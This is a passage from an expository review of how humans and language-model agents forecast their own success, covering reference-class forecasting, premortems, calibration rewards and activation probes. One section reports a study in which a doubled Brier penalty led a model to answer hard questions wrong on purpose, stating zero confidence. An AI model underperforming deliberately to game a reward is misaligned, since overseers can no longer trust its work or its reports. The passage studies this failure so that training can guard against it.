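Other researchers train the agent itself to look ahead. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the result of Qian and colleagues as a reason to start world modelling early in training. In *Internalizing the Future* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained a small model to write, before each action, what it expected to happen and how likely its plan was to succeed. Teaching it only the format of these previews lowered its average score on search questions from 38.2% to 37.4%, and the previews it wrote were convincing but had little to do with what followed.

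The researchers then added an earlier training stage, using records of agents at work that included summaries of what happened next. After this stage, learning the format raised the score from 39.9% to 41.8%. A final stage rewarded the model for predicting milestones that occurred and for stating probabilities close to the outcome. The finished model scored 50.6%, compared with 48.7% for a version that simulated the future without giving a probability. Zhang and colleagues do not report calibration error or AUROC in their main results, so the forecasts may have improved less than the answers.

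### Asking people to imagine more

In 2000, Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues tested whether people forecast better when they imagine a task going badly as well as smoothly. Participants described how their task could go wrong before predicting when they would finish, but their forecasts became neither later nor more accurate. They rated the pessimistic scenarios as less plausible than the optimistic ones, and disregarded even the plausible pessimistic ones. Plausible pessimistic scenarios did affect their forecasts when they predicted someone else's finishing time.

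Adding one scenario changes a forecast little if the forecaster gives it little weight. If a student gives a 10-day scenario a weight of 95% and a 30-day scenario 5%, her forecast rises from 10 days to 11. She may be right that this 30-day scenario is unlikely, but she mistakenly leaves out the many other ways she could be late, which together are quite likely.

Listing the parts of a task works better. In five experiments published in 2004, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans asked some people to break a task into its parts before estimating how long it would take. The tasks included holiday shopping, formatting a document and preparing food. Those who listed the parts gave longer estimates, and in three of the experiments their estimates were also less biased. The effect was larger for tasks with more parts.

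This pattern lengthens forecasts most for complicated tasks, so it could improve how forecasts rank tasks by length as well as their average level. But the experiments mainly show a change in the average, and longer estimates would be less accurate for the short or unfamiliar tasks that people already overestimate.

Thinking about the details can also backfire. In 2003 Roger Buehler and Dale Griffin found that people who focused on specific plans for their Christmas shopping became more optimistic about when they would finish. Listing the parts of a task reminds people of work they had forgotten, whereas a plan usually describes each part going well. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Buehler also suggests planning backwards from the finish, picturing the work as an observer would, or committing to do parts of the task at set times. Committing to set times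 makes the forecast more accurate by changing what the person does.

### Correcting a forecast with past outcomes

Reference-class forecasting bases a prediction on how similar projects went instead of on how the forecaster imagines this one will go. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes the method in three steps.

1. She chooses a reference class, such as the last ten theses in her department whose authors made a forecast at the same stage.
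2. She works out the distribution of outcomes. Dividing each author's actual time by the forecast gives 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2 and 3.0.
3. She places her own thesis in this distribution. The median ratio is 1.5, so her corrected forecast is 45 days. Eight of the ten ratios are 1.9 or less, so she should allow 57 days for an 80% chance of finishing.

The same list gives her a self-forecast. If the thesis is due in 50 days, she can take up to 1.67 times as long as she expects and still finish on time. Six of the ten authors stayed within that limit, so her chance of doing so is about 60%.

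In Flyvbjerg's data on transport projects, rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more, so the correction to a forecast can be large. Some of the overrun comes from planners who deliberately understate costs to get a project approved, so correcting their forecasts removes a deliberate bias that a student planning a thesis does not have.

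Flyvbjerg developed the method for such projects and argues that it works better than forecasting from a project's details. In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke provided more independent support by comparing it with standard methods on data from real projects. Flyvbjerg's method forecast cost and duration more accurately than Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model of the project many times with random delays. Running many rollouts may therefore be less accurate than using records of past projects, if good records exist.

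The corrected forecast depends on the reference class. If planners forecast that a busway will cost £100 million, the corrected figure is about £145 million if they class it with rail and £120 million if they class it with roads. A narrow class resembles the project more closely but contains fewer cases. If an agent has succeeded at seven of ten very similar tasks, its estimated success rate of 70% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 loosely similar tasks, the standard error would be under 2 points, but the rate might not apply to the new task.

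The reference class also has to include projects that never finished. Flyvbjerg retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team expected to write a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. An expert on the team then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up, and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and took eight years. Averaging only the finished projects would have corrected the time estimate but missed the 40% chance of failure.

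Multiplying every forecast by the same ratio leaves their order unchanged, so it doesn't improve discrimination. Reference-class forecasting improves discrimination only when the tasks belong to classes with different track records. It can also discard useful information. The students who forecast when they would finish a computer tutorial would have been less accurate if they had relied only on their usual finishing time.

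### Recalibration curves

An agent that has stored its forecasts has a reference class for each new one, the earlier tasks to which it gave the same number. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports such a record for a language model that answered forecasting questions. Answers to which the model gave a probability of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 were right 44% of the time. A recalibration curve would therefore replace 0.93 with 0.70, and 0.75 with 0.44.

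For values in between, Platt scaling fits a line to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)):

corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b

The line through these two points has a = 0.73 and b = −1.04, so it lowers a stated 0.85 to 0.56. It also lowers 0.5 to 0.26, which would be a mistake because the model was nearly calibrated below 0.5. A more flexible curve could correct only the high forecasts, but fitting it takes more past outcomes.

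No such curve can improve discrimination, because it keeps the forecasts in the same order and so leaves the AUROC unchanged. If the model gives 0.75 to both a success and a failure, both forecasts become 0.44. If it gives 0.93 to a failure and 0.75 to a success, the failure still has the higher forecast afterwards.

A curve can also go out of date. Claude Opus 4.8 overrated its work, but its successor, Opus 5, usually underrated its own, so a curve fitted to Opus 4.8 would make Opus 5's estimates worse.

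### Looking for reasons to fail

In a premortem, a method from the psychologist Gary Klein, team members imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. Its rationale comes partly from a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain. The researchers did not test whether the reasons were correct.

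In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had people evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than criticising it or listing its pros and cons did. There was no real outcome to compare with, so we can't tell whether the lower confidence was more accurate. Imagining an outcome tends to make it seem more likely, so a premortem could make people doubt even a good plan. A proper test would apply premortems to many plans and check whether confidence fell further for those that later failed.

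The prompt that told language models to look for bugs resembles a premortem. It had mixed results in a small test of this kind.

In mental contrasting, people imagine succeeding and also think about the main obstacle to success. In experiments published in 2001, Gabriele Oettingen, Hyeon-ju Pak and Karoline Schnetter compared it with imagining only the success or thinking only about the obstacles. After mental contrasting, people who expected to succeed were more committed to the goal, and people with low expectations were less committed. After the other two exercises, commitment did not depend on expectations in this way.

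The method therefore helps people act on a forecast they already have, much as a model with a sensible threshold accepts only the contracts it gives a high chance of success. It does not check the forecast, so someone who wrongly expects to fail may give up a goal they could have reached. Later trials, many of which added specific plans for dealing with the obstacle, found small to moderate improvements in how often people reached their goals. If people succeed more often, an optimistic forecast becomes more accurate even though the forecast itself stays the same.

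### Rewarding accurate confidence

Some language models became more selective after reading that they had failed earlier contracts, but that lesson lasts only as long as the conversation. Training can make the change permanent. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to answer a question and then state a probability q that its answer was correct. Its reward was:

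reward = c − (q − c)²

The value c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, so the model loses reward for confident mistakes and for low confidence in correct answers. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the model maximizes its average reward, at p², by stating q = p. Because p² rises with p, the model also increases its average reward by finding an answer more likely to be correct.

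The researchers trained models on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The comparison model received a reward only for correct answers.

| | Reward for correctness only | Reward for correctness and calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error on other kinds of question | 0.46 | 0.21 |
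| AUROC on other kinds of question | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The training improved discrimination as well as calibration, whereas a recalibration curve could have improved only calibration. Calibration carried over less well to new kinds of question. Simply telling the comparison model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. But the model states its confidence after answering, so these results concern reviewing an answer rather than forecasting one.

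A self-forecaster, unlike a weather forecaster, can make its forecast come true by failing on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards encourage this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the Brier penalty is doubled. An honest attempt, with probability p of success and stated confidence p, then has an average reward of p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. On these harder questions, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero is the better choice because its reward is zero.

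Tan and colleagues found this behaviour when they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a similar set of questions.

| Correct answers | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Brier penalty counted once | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Brier penalty counted twice | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Brier penalty and no reward for correctness | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The double penalty caused the largest proportional drop in accuracy on the hard questions. It made no clear difference on one set of mathematics problems, but reduced accuracy to almost zero on another. Anyone who trains a model to predict its own success therefore has to check its success rate as well as its calibration.

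Hathidara used a similar reward to train a small agent to predict, at each step of a household task, whether it would eventually succeed. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, while its success rate stayed at about 20%. Much of this improvement came from a general drop in the agent's confidence, which fell from an average of 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Failed attempts last longer than successful ones, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have given a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

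Discrimination over the first three steps also improved, with the AUROC rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, but this gain was in telling tasks apart, not attempts at the same task. In a set of text games, the agent got better at telling attempts apart early on, but the gain disappeared over a full game. Hathidara suggests training on contrasts between attempts at the same task. The robot world model that learned from altered actions had such contrasts and became better at separating successes from failures.

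### Predictors outside the agent

A separate program can also forecast an agent's success without asking the agent. One such program is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports a calibration error of 0.044 for a probe on the model that answered forecasting questions, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities.

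*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests why a probe can do better. In a 7-billion-parameter model, probes could predict both the model's real accuracy and the confidence it would state, but from unrelated activation patterns. The model thus contained information about its accuracy that it did not use when stating its confidence.

Probes also predict some failures poorly. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) probed activations from before the model began its answer. When one model reasoned at length, a simple probe predicted its success with an AUROC of only 0.64, although a more complex one reached 0.76. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that a probe detected near misses more reliably than failures caused by a lack of ability. An agent most needs to foresee failures caused by a lack of ability, because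 trying again will not help.

Another kind of predictor reads the record of an agent's work so far. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) compared such predictors with scores that ignored what the agent had done. They used attempts by seven models at 500 software problems and tested the predictors on the 2,840 attempts still running after 20 steps.

| Basis of the forecast | AUROC, all attempts | AUROC, different models on the same problem |
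|---|---|---|
| Share of 16 other models that failed the problem | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| The model's overall failure rate | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| The record of the attempt so far | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The other models' results work like a very narrow reference class, and separated successes from failures far better than the record of the attempt did. Adding that record to the first two scores brought no measurable improvement. A new problem has no such results, but its description can partly replace them. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites a predictor that reached an AUROC of 0.79 from the problem statement alone and 0.84 with further task features.

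Self-knowledge may add little to such a forecast. Shi and Assunção also analysed repeated attempts by two older Llama models at 522 problems. Problem difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between attempts by the same model accounted for 42%. Only 4.6% came from one model being especially good or bad at a particular problem. Even if a model knew its own particular strengths perfectly before starting, that knowledge would help it predict only this 4.6%.

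A predictor could in principle detect during an attempt that it is going badly. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by comparing successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task. Predictors had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55 early in the attempt, though they improved later. Stopping unpromising attempts early would save enough computation to be worthwhile only at an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Using forecasts of difficulty to allocate a fixed budget among tasks worked better.
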